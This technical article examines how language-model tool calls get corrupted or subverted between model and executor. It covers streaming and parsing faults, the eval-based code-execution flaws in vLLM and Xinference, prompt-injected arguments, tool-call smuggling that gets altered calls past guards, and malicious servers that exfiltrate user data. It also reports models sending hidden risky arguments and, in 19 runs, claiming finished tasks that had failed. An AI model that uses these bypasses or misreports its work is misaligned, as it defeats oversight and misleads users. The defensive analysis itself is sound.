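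Some developers have tried to reject every truncated call. In *fix: Throw TokenLimitReachedException on truncated tool calls*, chloe-pomegranate proposed that a WordPress library raise an error whenever a reply with a tool call ends at the token limit, instead of returning the call with missing or incomplete arguments. WordPress closed the proposal without merging it. Vercel made a similar change in AI SDK 7.0.70, which, according to its release notes, stops tools from running automatically after an "unsafe finish reason". Checking only the stop reason would still have missed the truncated calls that DashScope reported as normal.

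### Fragments joined in the wrong way

A complete stream can also produce a wrong call if software joins its fragments incorrectly. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested vLLM 0.32.0's parser for Python-style calls with a call that contained the `path` argument twice, first as `report.pdf` and then as `../secrets.env`. The parser kept the second path when it read the whole response at once, but when streaming it produced `report.pdf.env`, a path that appears nowhere in the input.

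The streaming parser rewrites the call as JSON each time more text arrives and sends only the part it hasn't sent yet. The lengths of the two paths suggest how the odd name arose:

```
Already sent:   {"path": "report.pdf
New version:    {"path": "../secrets.env"}
Sent next:                          .env"}
```

A parser that skips as many characters as it has already sent works only if each new version begins with the previous one. A repeated argument breaks that condition. Suppose the parser has sent `report.pdf`, and the repeated argument changes the value to `../secrets.env`. Because `report.pdf` and `../secrets` both have ten characters, the parser sends only `.env` and the closing marks. The result is valid JSON with a plausible file name, `report.pdf.env`, so it would pass both parsing and schema validation.

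Replies with several tool calls add another way to go wrong, because the fragments of different calls can arrive in alternation. Anthropic's API gives each block of a reply an index for this reason. Docker's agent ignored the index and kept a single "current" tool ID, which each new call overwrote. mcavage-docker (2026), in *fix(anthropic): route input_json deltas by content-block index*, reproduced the fault with two calls. The first ended up with no arguments, and the second with a mixture of both:

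```
{"refresh_id":"abc-{"category":"tool_failure",def"}"summary":"x"}
```

In actual use, Docker's agent made about 18 calls in one turn, and five failed with JSON errors. The fault occurred whenever fragments from different calls alternated, but it looked random because each failed call worked when the agent retried it alone. Because the mixed fragments didn't parse, the agent reported an error and ran nothing. A repair program might have turned them into valid JSON, and the agent would then have run one call with pieces of another. The proposed fix stores a tool ID for each index.

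In OpenClaw, text that belonged to tool calls ended up as the names of files and folders. Wu Long, in *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem*, describes the case, which is issue 56560 in the agent's bug tracker. A user had given a web-search task to a sub-agent that ran Kimi K2.5 through two intermediaries, OpenRouter and DeepInfra. Afterwards the workspace contained entries such as these:

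```
directory   '. "path": "'
directory   '.functions.write:8  \n{"path": "'
directory   ':mkdir -p '
file        '.functions.write:0  \n{"'
```

Wu Long attributes the listing to the failure of three safeguards: the model wrote malformed calls, the streaming parser let the fragments through when it should have rejected them, and the write tool accepted paths full of JSON punctuation. The listing is a direct record, but the post only approximates what the model wrote, so the first two steps are inferences.

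The names come from tool-call text. `functions.write:8` has the form of Kimi's call IDs, and in raw Kimi K2 output that the user CaryH posted on Hugging Face, the JSON arguments come right after the ID and a marker. The directory names also end where an absolute path would begin. If the write tool received `.functions.write:8 {"path": "/home/...` as a single path, it would create a folder named with everything before the first slash. The same goes for `:mkdir -p `, which normally comes before a path. So the tool probably received long strings containing most of another call, not just short fragments. The file names end in other places, so this doesn't explain every entry.

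Such strings could come from a parser that missed the boundary between two calls, as in Wu Long's account, or from the model itself, which could have written them inside the `path` argument of a well-formed call. Trilogy AI's *Taming Tool Calling with Kimi K2.5* reports a path from the same model that contained an entire command for drafting an email. If the model wrote the strings here too, the parser read the call correctly, and strict parsing would not have helped. Wu Long suggests that the write tool reject paths containing quotation marks, braces or line breaks. This would catch most of these entries under either explanation, but it would miss a shortened path with none of those characters, such as `/home/ana`.

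OpenClaw's own repair code for Kimi is an unlikely cause. According to OpenClaw's *Agents*, a code change from March 2026, it runs only with a different provider setting, `kimi-coding`, and only when one to three stray characters follow a complete object. It does not change incomplete JSON.

### Anthropic's rules for unvalidated arguments

Anthropic documents a procedure for assembling fragments that avoids most of these faults. By default, its API holds back each argument's value until it is complete and valid. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes an option that turns this off for a tool, so that a long document starts to arrive at once. The joined text may then be invalid or incomplete. The harness should handle each call as follows:

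```
block starts:       buffer[index] = ""
fragment arrives:   buffer[index] += fragment
block ends:         try to parse buffer[index]
                    if that fails, don't run the tool
```

The block's first event contains an empty object, `{}`, as a placeholder for the input. A harness that treated this placeholder as the arguments would run the tool without any. Keeping a buffer for each index prevents the fault in Docker, and waiting for the block to end prevents the early finish in AI SDK.

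Anthropic also tells developers to check the stop reason, because a reply can reach its token limit in the middle of an argument. Developers can then repeat the request with a higher limit or repair the partial input. The documentation doesn't distinguish between tools, so a developer who chooses repair has to decide whether a partial command is safe to run. The default buffering should keep out half-written values, but a field the model hadn't reached, such as `dry_run`, will still be missing.

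If the text doesn't parse, the harness should send it back to the model as a failed tool result, wrapped in an object with one key:

```json
{"INVALID_JSON": "the text that did not parse"}
```

The wrapper shows the model that its JSON was invalid and keeps the original text for debugging. For a truncated call, the harness should also mention the token limit. Otherwise, the model may write the same long file again, as happened in Qwen Code.

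## Converting argument values, filling defaults and dropping fields

A tool call can be valid JSON and still not match the arguments its tool accepts. The model may put a number in quotation marks, give one file name where the tool takes a list, leave out a setting or add one that doesn't exist. Software often adjusts such calls before running them, and this can change what the tool does.

### Changing a value's type

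These conversions are all useful in some cases, but each can also change the action:

| Conversion | The model writes | The tool receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to number | `"version": "1.10"` | `1.1` | Installs version 1.1, a much older release |
| Text to boolean | `"overwrite": "false"` | `true` | Replaces the existing file |
| Single value to list | `"folders": "budget, 2026"` | `["budget", "2026"]` | Deletes two folders instead of the one named `budget, 2026` |
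| JSON text to data | `"content": "{\"debug\": true}"` | An object | A Python tool may save `{'debug': True}`, which isn't valid JSON |

Python and JavaScript treat any non-empty string as true, so a program that relies on the language's built-in boolean conversion turns the string `"false"` into true.

The software mishandles the version number and the configuration file only if it converts every value that looks like a number or JSON. If it checks the schema first, it leaves both values unchanged because the schema specifies text for them. The schema helps less with the folders because it requires a list, and the software could produce a valid one either by splitting the text at the comma or by keeping it as a single item.

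Some tool-call formats require conversion. In the tagged format of Qwen3 models, every argument arrives as plain text, so the parser needs the schema to determine whether `30` is a number. The Qwen3 parser in vllm-mlx, a program for running models, uses the schema's types to convert arguments. *agent-harness-rs 0.2.1*, an agent library in Rust, also converts values such as `"30"` and `"true"` when the schema requires another type. If the result still has errors, the library restores the whole original input to "never make a bad input differently-bad".

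A number can change even when the model writes it correctly. Many programs store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³ (9,007,199,254,740,992) exactly. The next whole number rounds down to 2⁵³, so a tool told to refund order 9007199254740993 could refund order 9007199254740992 instead. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found a serving stack that loses digits this way, but they withhold its name while their security report is open.

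Python's standard JSON parser accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), which is not valid JSON. Testing whether `NaN` is greater than any number returns false, so a payment tool that refuses amounts greater than 100 would let `NaN` through unless it also checked for `NaN`.

The same paper compares two official software development kits (SDKs) for the Model Context Protocol, which developers use to build tool servers. Of 24 unusual values, at least one SDK accepted 22, and on 21 of those one SDK ran the call while the other refused it. The same call from a model can therefore work with one tool server and fail with another. One SDK converts the text `"12"` into the number 12 and accepts whole numbers above 2⁵³, while the other rejects both. The disagreement is narrower than the count suggests, because 20 of the 21 values were very large whole numbers.

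### Docker's four repairs

Docker's agent converts a value only when the tool can't use it as it stands. trungutt (2026), in *feat(tools): generic input-shape repair for tool calls (validate-then-repair)*, describes the design, which Docker merged in May 2026:

```
decode(arguments, tool):
    decode the arguments into the tool's declared fields
        if that works, run the tool
    for each top-level field whose value has the wrong type:
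        try the four repairs, in a fixed order
    if at least one repair applied, decode again
        if that works, log the repairs and run the tool
    return the original error to the model
```

Three of the repairs produce a list. If a tool expects a list of paths, they make these changes:

| The model writes | The tool receives |
|---|---|
| `"paths": "[\"a\",\"b\"]"` | `["a", "b"]` |
| `"paths": "foo.txt"` | `["foo.txt"]` |
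| `"paths": {"path": "foo.txt"}` | `["foo.txt"]` |

The remaining repair removes a `null` field if the tool takes a simple value there, such as a number, and the tool then receives the default value for that type. The order of the repairs matters because the text `["a","b"]` can also be treated as a single string. If the agent tried the second row's repair first, it would produce a list with one item, a file called `["a","b"]`.

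According to trungutt, open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM keep making these mistakes with every tool that takes a list. The old error messages were hard to read, so the models usually repeated the mistake on the next attempt. trungutt says the input is valid in 95% of cases but gives no measurements to support this or to show how often each mistake occurs. trungutt does give figures for a related problem: before writing an earlier syntax repair for the `edit_file` tool, trungutt found malformed arguments in 11 of 53 calls to it.

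Checking the type first protects text that only looks like JSON. If the model writes `[1,2,3]` to a file, the tool declares the content as text, so the first decode succeeds and the repairs never run. The unwrapping helper in PDE-Agents could use the same check.

A wrong type shows that the model made a mistake, but not always what the correct value is. If the model calls Docker's `create_directory` tool with `"src, tests"`, the repair produces a list with one item, and the tool creates a single directory named `src, tests`. The repair for objects is riskier because, as trungutt describes it, it checks only that the object has one entry with a value of the right type and ignores the entry's name. A call to `remove_directory` with `{"except": "src"}` would become a request to remove `src`. Models probably write such calls very rarely, but requiring the name to be `path` or something similar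 would prevent this conversion.

trungutt argues that the repairs are safe because they never change content, and contrasts them with an earlier proposal to let `edit_file` accept search text that only roughly matches the file. Docker closed that proposal as too dangerous. The distinction holds for the text of a file. But a path isn't content in this sense, and it determines which directory the agent removes.

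Each successful repair adds a log entry with the name of the tool and the repairs applied, so developers can see which models make which mistakes. The entry omits the values before and after the repair, so developers can't tell from the log whether a repair was right. Docker later published the code as a separate library, *aijson* (2026), which can report repairs to the application that uses it. Neither version reports successful repairs to the model, so the model gets no feedback that could change how it writes the next call.

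Codebuff, another coding agent, repairs search arguments but rejects malformed file writes. This makes sense because the agent can repeat a search that returned the wrong results, whereas a bad write may destroy text that the user can't recover. Docker applies its repairs to both reading files and removing directories. It could keep its type check and return an error for any removal that needs a repair.

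### A parser that ran arguments as code

A converter also needs a rule for values whose type the schema doesn't specify. vLLM's parser for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model passed such values to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Anyone who could get the model to write Python code in such an argument could run that code on the server (CVE-2025-9141).

`eval` is convenient for converting values because it turns `[1, 2]` into a list and `True` into a boolean. But it evaluates any Python expression, including one that opens a file or starts another program. An attack would go like this:

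1. The attacker sends the server a request that declares a tool with an argument of no recognised type.
2. The prompt leads the model to call this tool, with Python code as the argument.
3. The parser passes the argument to `eval` to convert it.
4. Python runs the code with the server's permissions, before the parser has returned a tool call.

A guard in the harness can't stop this, because it has no call to check until the parser finishes. Isolating the computer that runs the tools doesn't help either, because the attacker's code runs on the machine that hosts the model. That machine may also be handling other customers' requests.

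vLLM's own advisory, published by russellb (2025), in *Remote code execution in the vllm tool call parser for Qwen3-Coder*, lists three conditions. The server must have automatic tool calling switched on, its operator must have selected the `qwen3_coder` parser, and the argument's type must be missing or unrecognised. The last condition gives little protection against someone who sends requests directly, because the sender also supplies the tool declarations and can simply leave the type out.

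The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and vLLM fixed it in 0.10.1.1. The advisory appeared on 20 August 2025. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting vllm package* (2025) credits Levi Gross with the discovery and traces the flaw to `convert_param_value`, which converts arguments. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), a record in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

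Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important but not critical, because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That may understate the risk for applications that already offered the model a tool with an untyped argument and let it read web pages. Instructions on a page might have led the model to write the code into that argument. The page's author would not have needed a login, because the parser treated the argument the same way whoever had influenced it.

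A year later, the same mistake came to light in Xinference, another program for running models. According to the security company Rapid7, versions up to 2.5.0 passed the arguments of Llama 3 tool calls to `eval`. An attacker could exploit this without a login, using only a prompt that influenced what the model wrote. OpenCVE's *Xinference* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10 and lists 2.7.0 as the fixed version.

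Python's `ast.literal_eval` is safer for this purpose because it reads values such as numbers, text and lists but doesn't call functions. vllm-mlx uses it together with a JSON parser for complex values. If an argument has no declared type, a parser can also leave the text unconverted for the tool to handle.

### Search patterns that hang the server

A parser can also fail before it has any values to convert. Many parsers find tool calls with regular expressions, which are patterns describing the text to look for. Some patterns take extremely long to process text that nearly matches, so a single reply can keep the server busy.

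This happens when a pattern has one repetition inside another. For example, a pattern might match one or more groups of letters, each at least one letter long, followed by a closing bracket. Thirty letters can be divided into groups in 2²⁹ ways, or about 537 million. If the bracket is missing, a simple matching program may try all of them before reporting no match, and each extra letter doubles the number.

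vLLM's parser for Python-style calls had a nested pattern that caused this problem. OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) lists versions from 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.9.0 as affected, with a severity of 6.5. OSV's *CVE-2025-71379* (2026) describes slow patterns in other parts of vLLM, including its parser for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. That flaw has a severity of 5.3, and vLLM 0.9.0 no longer has it.

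A related flaw lasted longer. vLLM lets a client supply a regular expression that the model's output must match. According to Rapid7, versions before 0.24.0 set no time limit on processing the expression, so one request could hang a worker process indefinitely. These flaws can stop a server from answering users, but unlike the use of `eval`, they don't let an attacker run code.

### Missing fields and their defaults

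A schema can give an optional argument a default value, but the default is only a note. If the model leaves the argument out, the tool uses that value only if some component inserts it or the tool's own code uses the same default.

Take the earlier tool that deletes old files, and suppose its schema gives `dry_run` a default of `true`. The model wants a list of the files, so it sends only `{"folder": "reports"}`. The result depends on what the software does with the missing field:

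| Treatment of the missing field | Value of `dry_run` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A component inserts the schema's default | `true` | The tool lists the files |
| The tool's code has its own default of `false` | `false` | The tool deletes the files |
| A Go program uses the language's standard value for booleans | `false` | The tool deletes the files |

The call is valid under the schema, so neither a better model nor a stricter JSON parser would prevent the deletion. Docker's treatment of `null` can cause a similar problem. If the model writes `null` for a limit, a Go program normally ends up with 0, and some tools treat 0 as no limit.

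Models often leave out optional arguments. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz had six commercial models each make 40 calls to a tool that had an optional argument with a default. Five of the models left the argument out every time. In OpenAI's strict mode, which constrains the output to the schema, the calls were always complete. The test used a single tool, so it doesn't give a general rate, but it shows that developers can't rely on the model to write out a default.

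To find out how many real tools this could affect, the researchers collected the schemas of 5,778 tools from six official reference servers for the Model Context Protocol and the 100 most-used servers in Smithery, a public registry. Removing duplicates left 4,693 schemas. They checked each with four validator setups, and compared a call that omitted the default values with the same call after a program had filled them in.

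The result differed for 558 schemas, or 11.9%, across 64 of the 106 servers. For 17 of these, the validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid, because different versions of the JSON Schema standard give some keywords different meanings. Almost none of the schemas specified the version they used. For the other 541, the tool received different arguments depending on whether a component filled in the defaults.

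The arguments could differ for 11.9% of schemas, but the share of tools that would act differently is probably much smaller. Many developers copy the schema's default from the tool's code, or generate the schema from that code, so the tool uses the same value whether or not the default is filled in. The survey didn't run the tools, so it can't show how many have a mismatch like the one in the table. As with truncated calls, making a dangerous setting a required argument removes the risk.

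### Fields that the schema doesn't declare

A model can also add an argument that the tool doesn't have. Suppose the deletion tool has no `dry_run` setting, but the model adds `"dry_run": true` because many similar tools have one. If the software drops the unknown field, the tool deletes the files, and the model may tell the user that it only listed them. If the software rejects the call, the model gets an error and can find another way to list the files.

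Dropping extra fields is common. According to Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, the request handlers in the official SDKs do it, and so does Go's standard JSON decoder. Docker's agent uses that decoder for its first, strict attempt, so a call with an extra field passes as valid unless the tool adds its own check. Because the call passes, the agent neither repairs it nor logs a repair.

Other software, including some gateways that translate between providers' formats, keeps unknown fields and passes them on. If a tool accepts settings that aren't in its schema, the model might guess the name of one and switch on something the developer never meant to offer.

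In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this. They wrote six tools whose public schemas omitted some arguments the server would accept. For example, a file tool had a hidden `delete` setting, and a messaging tool could secretly copy in another recipient. The tasks required abilities that only the hidden settings provided. In half of the tests, the instructions also told the model to try its best with the tool even if the documented arguments weren't enough.

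In 768 tests across 16 models, the models sent a risky hidden argument six times (0.78%). Qwen2.5-7B sent three, Llama-3.1-8B two and Qwen2.5-14B one. The eight commercial models sent none. The rate fell from 0.93% to 0.60% when models were told to use only documented arguments, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The measure also excludes harmless hidden arguments and names that matched no real setting, so models may invent arguments more often than these rates indicate. For example, an invented `dry_run` would not count, though dropping it could cause a deletion.

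Most tools accept undeclared fields at the validation stage. In the survey of deployed tools, every schema served by the registry allowed them at its top level. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend that SDKs keep only the fields in the approved schema, which stops hidden settings from reaching the tool. But dropping a field is dangerous when it is a safety setting that the model invented. Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` makes a validator reject the call in both cases, which then requires another request to the model.

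## When the component that checks a call and the one that runs it read it differently

A guard can apply the right policy and still let the wrong call run if the executor uses a different parsing library. When the two libraries parse the same text differently, the guard approves one call and the executor runs another. This can happen even when the text is valid JSON and neither component repairs it. A command can also change later, as it passes from the executor through a shell to the program that runs it.

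### One string, two calls

Bray's standard recommends, but doesn't require, unique names in a JSON object, and it calls the behaviour of software that receives a repeated name "unpredictable". Many parsers keep the last value, some reject the object, some return every copy, and a few keep the first value. *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, cites a test in which 7 of 49 parsers kept the first.

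Go's default parser also ignores letter case, so it treats `path` and `Path` as the same field. If an object has both, the parser keeps whichever comes later. According to Go's documentation, the parser prefers an exact match, but Trail of Bits found that it doesn't. None of the default parsers the company tested in other languages ignore case.

| Arguments | Parser that keeps the first copy | Python's default parser | Go's default parser |
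|---|---|---|---|
| `{"path": "a.txt", "path": "b.txt"}` | `a.txt` | `b.txt` | `b.txt` |
| `{"path": "a.txt", "Path": "b.txt"}` | `a.txt` | `a.txt`, plus a separate field `Path` | `b.txt` |

With the second object, a guard written in Python would check `a.txt`, and an executor written in Go would open `b.txt`.

Escapes cause a different mismatch. JSON allows a numeric code in place of any character in a string, and every JSON parser turns the code back into the character. A filter that searches the raw text for a forbidden word doesn't decode these escapes, so it can miss a word that is in the parsed call the executor receives.

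Attackers exploited such mismatches long before agents existed. In HTTP request smuggling, two web servers parse the boundary between requests differently, which lets an attacker get a request past the server that checks them. Trail of Bits describes a common arrangement in which a proxy relies on a separate service to check whether a user may perform an action. If the two parse the request differently, the service approves a harmless action and the proxy forwards a forbidden one. The company has found authentication bypasses of this kind in its audits.

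The database CouchDB had the same fault within a single product. Each user's record lists their roles, and ordinary users may not give themselves any. Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) explains that the database read this record with two parsers, one in JavaScript and one in Erlang. If the list of roles appeared twice, CouchDB used the second copy to check whether to accept the record and the first to set the new user's permissions. Ordinary users could therefore make themselves administrators.

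CouchDB's developers fixed this by making the Erlang parser keep the last copy too. Both parsers then kept the same copy, but the database still accepted the ambiguous record, and any other program that read it might keep a different one. The Go Blog cites the CouchDB flaw as a reason to reject repeated names. According to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, the new version of Go's parser rejects them by default, whereas the old version accepts them.

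### Fixes that moved the problem

The Model Context Protocol's official SDK for Go used Go's parser, which ignored letter case when matching field names. A policy program that looked for exact field names could therefore miss a message that the SDK would accept. GitHub's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), published on 26 February, rates the flaw 7.0 out of 10 and lists version 1.3.1 as the fix. That version replaced Go's parser with a case-sensitive library.

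The new library also treated some different names as equal. It ignored an invisible null character at the end of a name, so a field with that character added to its name could override the original. GitHub's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026) appeared three weeks after the first advisory and rates this flaw higher, at 8.2. Version 1.4.1 of the SDK fixes it. Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported both flaws.

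Envoy AI Gateway, which passes messages between agents and tool servers, could misread a call and then send its misreading on as a new, standard message. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes how the gateway used a field with unusual capitals instead of the properly named one. The tool server received no sign that the original call had been ambiguous, so even the strictest parser there could not have caught the change. Version 0.6.0 fixed the flaw in May 2026. The advisory rates it 3.7, or low, which seems too mild for anyone who relied on a check in front of the gateway, because an attacker could bypass that check.

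### Testing parsers against each other

Each advisory treats the disagreement as a bug in one product, but Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz treat all these disagreements as one class of attack, which they name tool-call smuggling. To measure how common they are, they built a test harness that gives identical bytes to twelve parser configurations and five schema validators. Each component runs its real code and returns either an error or the call it read. A comparison program then checks whether two components accepted the same text but returned different calls.

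The test of repeated and disguised keys used 22 inputs. Seven repeated a key exactly, four added a null character to the copy, and eleven changed the copy's letter case. Eleven of the parser configurations reflect software in use. They form 55 pairs, and in 43 of those pairs the two configurations read at least one input differently. Ordinary inputs caused no disagreement in any pair.

The figure of 43 depends on which parsers the researchers chose, and three of the eleven are Python's parser with different settings. It also isn't a rate for real traffic, because the researchers wrote the inputs to provoke disagreement. But it does mean that a developer who combines a guard and an executor from different projects should expect them to disagree on some input.

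The component that checks a call and the one that runs it can read it differently even when both are written in the same programming language. In the test, two Go libraries handled some inputs differently, as did two versions of one library. But two official Model Context Protocol SDKs handled all 22 of these inputs the same way, although they differ in the types of values they accept.

The researchers then tried to exploit parsing disagreements in benchmark tasks with invented customers and data. They assumed an attacker who controls a gateway between the model and the agent and can alter calls in transit. In one test, the guard approved cancelling the user's own airline reservation, but the executor cancelled another customer's and refunded $1,203. In another, a tool ran an extra shell command. In the last, the executor created a file whose name the guard should have blocked. Each time,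 the audit log showed only the approved call, so someone reviewing it later would find nothing wrong.

An attacker in that position could replace the call outright, but a guard placed after the gateway could then refuse the replacement, as the guards in these tests did when the researchers sent openly malicious calls. Smuggling gets past such a guard, provided the altered text reaches both components intact. Many client libraries remove repeated keys when they rewrite a call, but they keep keys with changed letter case.

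Two components can also read every argument the same way and still confuse one call with another. A response may contain several calls, each with an ID. In another test, the guard matched approvals to calls by their order, while the executor looked calls up by ID. When the IDs were inconsistent, a deletion that the guard had denied ran in 10 of 18 runs. The researchers wrote this guard and the lookup rules themselves, so the result shows that the fault is possible, but not how many products have it.

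### What models copy from a document

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested what an attacker who controls only a web page or document could get into a tool call. They gave ten models a document that asked them to copy unusual keys and values exactly into their next call. In 25 trials per model, no model put a repeated or disguised key into the call itself.

This is good evidence about the models and APIs together, but weaker evidence about the models alone. For seven of the ten models, the researchers received arguments that an API or router had already processed, which would hide a repeated key. They could see the raw text in 75 of the trials and in 120 more with other wordings, and none of it contained a repeated key.

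The result reversed when an argument was itself supposed to contain JSON text, such as a block of settings. The models then copied the odd keys faithfully:

| Key in the document | Calls in which the copy kept it |
|---|---|
| Repeated | 81 of 86 |
| With a null character added | 65 of 78 |
| With different letter case | 82 of 84 |

The researchers replayed the 84 calls in the last row through a Python guard and a Go parser. In 82 of them, the guard approved a read while the Go parser returned the attacker's value. The contrast probably arises because a model composes the call's own fields to match the tool, but copies a block of settings as text, including its quirks. The opening is fairly narrow, since only 24 of the 5,778 deployed tools the researchers surveyed state in their descriptions that an argument takes JSON text.

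The attack with the blocked file name failed when a model wrote the call. The executor never created the blocked file in 100 calls that carried the name in some form. In 72 of them, the model spelled the name plainly and the guard refused the call. In most of the others, the model treated the disguise as ordinary characters, so the call created a harmless file with an odd name.

A model's resistance to malicious instructions is a poor guide to whether it will copy a disguised value into a tool call. Qwen3.8-27B never followed an instruction hidden in a document in 25 trials, but it copied a disguised value into its call in 19 of 25. Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction every time and never copied the value. A test that measures only whether models follow injected instructions would rate Qwen3.8-27B as safe.

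A malicious tool server can exploit this mismatch with ordinary JSON. It can offer a tool under a familiar name but add a required field, while the guard keeps checking calls against the approved schema for that name. In the main test, a note said what belonged in the field, and three models sent the name of the user's workstation in 29 of 30 trials. On ten other tools, they sent the user's email address in 133 of 150 attempts, and Anthropic's safety classifier stopped the other 17. The guard approved the calls because the approved schema allowed undeclared fields, and its log omitted the extra field.

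### Why only one defence held

The study compared five defences, assuming an attacker who knows which one is in use. One was a provider's strict mode, which constrains what the model generates but has no control over text that a gateway changes afterwards. The researchers tested the other four on nine combinations of a crafted input and an executor:

| Defence | What the guard does | Attacks that succeeded, out of 9 |
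|---|---|---|
| None | Checks its own reading of the call | 9 |
| Strict validation | Also checks the arguments against the schema | 9 |
| Two parsers | Rejects the call if two parsers disagree | 3 or 1, depending on the parsers |
| One parse at the guard | Checks the parsed call, then forwards the original text | 9 |
| Shared parse | Checks the parsed call, and the executor runs that same call | 0 |

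Strict validation doesn't stop these calls because the crafted arguments fit the schema. Comparing the output of two parsers catches only the inputs on which those two disagree, and the executor may use a third. The comparison also doesn't help when a filter searches the raw text for forbidden words and misses one written with escape sequences, since both parsers decode it in the same way. If the guard parses the call but the executor still receives the original text, the executor interprets that text separately, so the two don't share a parse.

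The shared parse removes that choice. In outline:

```
call = parse(text), including arguments marked as JSON text
call = only the fields in the approved schema, with defaults filled in
if the guard approves call:
    same program:       give call to the executor
    another program:    write call out in one standard form,
                        seal it together with its ID, and send it
```

The seal is a code that the guard computes from the call with a secret key. The executor has the same key and checks the code before it parses anything, so a gateway between them can't alter the call or attach an old approval to a new call. Filling in defaults before the check also ensures that the guard checks the same value the tool uses for a setting the model left out.

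For a larger test, the researchers generated 7,412 inputs by combining changes to keys, values and numbers. They paired a guard that kept the first copy of a repeated key with a Python executor. Without a defence, 361 of the inputs made the executor run the attacker's action. Most inputs were therefore harmless to this pair anyway, so the baseline for judging a defence is 361, not 7,412. Strict validation reduced the number to 352, and a single parse at the guard left it at 361. With the shared parse, no attack got through on any of six pairings of guard and executor. The shared parse also let through all 1,120 ordinary calls that commercial models had written for the study.

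Removing any part of the design brought some attacks back. When the software kept undeclared fields, 48 inputs succeeded on one executor. When it left JSON text inside arguments unparsed, up to 148 inputs succeeded, as did all 154 odd keys and escapes that models had copied into such text. Without the seal, keys that an attacker inserted after the guard's check worked on five of the six executors.

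The design has several practical gaps. It doesn't check the types of values, and it can't handle schemas that offer a choice between alternative structures. It parses JSON text inside an argument only if the operator has marked that argument, and none of the schemas in the survey include such a mark. The seal doesn't stop an attacker who has the key. It also doesn't stop someone from sending the same approved call twice within a short period, which could repeat a payment, unless the executor records which approvals it has used.

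Dropping undeclared fields also carries the risk shown earlier by the invented `dry_run`. Rejecting the whole call avoids that risk, and in the tests with the extra field, rejection stopped every call that included it.

A person who approves calls can be misled in the same way as a guard program, because the approval window shows one component's reading of the call and the executor may act on another. Showing the raw text helps little, since a repeated key or a letter written as an escape code is easy to overlook. If the harness parses each call once and all components use the result, it can show the person the parsed call that will run.

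Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent nine private reports to eight projects. Three were about deployed products in which the check and the action treated letter case differently.

### A correct call on its way through the shell

Sharing one parse between the checker and the executor guarantees only that the executor receives the approved command. The executor normally passes that command to a shell, which parses it again. Yang and colleagues divide the command's path into five hops: the harness writes out the arguments, a wrapper passes them to the shell, the shell parses them, the operating system hands them to the target program, and that program parses them again.

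Each hop can change a correct command. One may remove quotation marks, so that `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. Another may cut off a long command or replace a character that has a special meaning in the shell. A value that contains a space may arrive as two values. For example, if a command to delete the folder `old reports` loses its quotation marks, the program will try to delete `old` and `reports` instead.

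To measure this, the researchers started each recorded command the way the harness would, but replaced the program at the end with a "witness" that only reports what it received. They couldn't rerun the commands unchanged because some would delete files or change live systems. For Windows PowerShell, they calculated the script that the shell would run and parsed it without executing it.

They then compared the two versions with the receiver's own parser. A plain text comparison would find too many changes, because shells often have several ways to write the same thing. In a sample of 35 pairs with the same meaning, the text comparison classified 15 as different.

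The main collection contains 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions in which six developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on Windows. The published rates are for "exposed" calls, which contain features that a hop might alter. For Bash, these features are long commands, embedded blocks of text and pairs of backslashes.

| Calls | Number | Changed on the way |
|---|---|---|
| All shell calls | 47,828 | 1,199 (2.5%) |
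| Exposed calls | 11,982 | 1,199 (10.0%) |
| Exposed calls through Claude Code's Bash tool | 7,491 | 902 (12.0%) |

The widely quoted 12.0% is the rate for one tool's riskier calls on Windows. Across all recorded calls, the rate was about one in forty, which is still high for an agent that runs hundreds of commands a day. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the tests used each harness's shortest wrapper, and longer wrappers cut off more commands.

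Backslashes were the main source of silent errors. The Windows version of Bash merged pairs of them into one, which can alter a search pattern or a file path. Of 663 such calls that ran, 535 (80.7%) performed the wrong action with no error message. Truncated commands usually failed visibly, since a missing quotation mark or bracket causes a shell error.

Results were much better on Linux. When a harness passed the command to the shell as a single argument, the command arrived unchanged in every test, including 161,214 Codex calls from two outside developers. Commands changed only in harnesses that processed them first. One of these, Terminus-2, types commands into an interactive shell as a person would, and the shell may treat an exclamation mark as a request to repeat an earlier command.

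### Why the model gets the blame

A shell's error message refers to the text the shell received. The agent's log contains the text the model wrote and the error, but nothing from the steps between the model and the shell, so the model appears to have made a syntax error.

Yang and colleagues had people label the causes of 102 failures from the recorded sessions, and the labelers attributed 56 to the path. The researchers then gave the logs to a language model, using an established method for finding the cause of an agent's failure. It attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the agent's model (the 95.1% given earlier). Two other versions of the method attributed more failures to the path, but they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. The researchers' own method, which uses the witnesses, found 54 of the 56 path failures and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

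The sample doesn't give the true share of path failures, because the researchers sampled each of their method's verdicts separately. A larger set of 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error is more informative. Their method traced 306 of these failures (72%) to the path, 84 to the model, and 36 to another program that the command had started.

A misleading error may also lead the agent to rewrite a correct command or give up. Of those 306 failures, the agent recovered from 162 by retrying, abandoned 30 after further attempts and never retried the other 114.

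Sometimes the agent doesn't notice a failure. In a small test, 13 models had to save a change to a program and include a description of the change that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the intended description arrived in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs the model still reported that it had finished the task.

### Repairing the path or refusing the call

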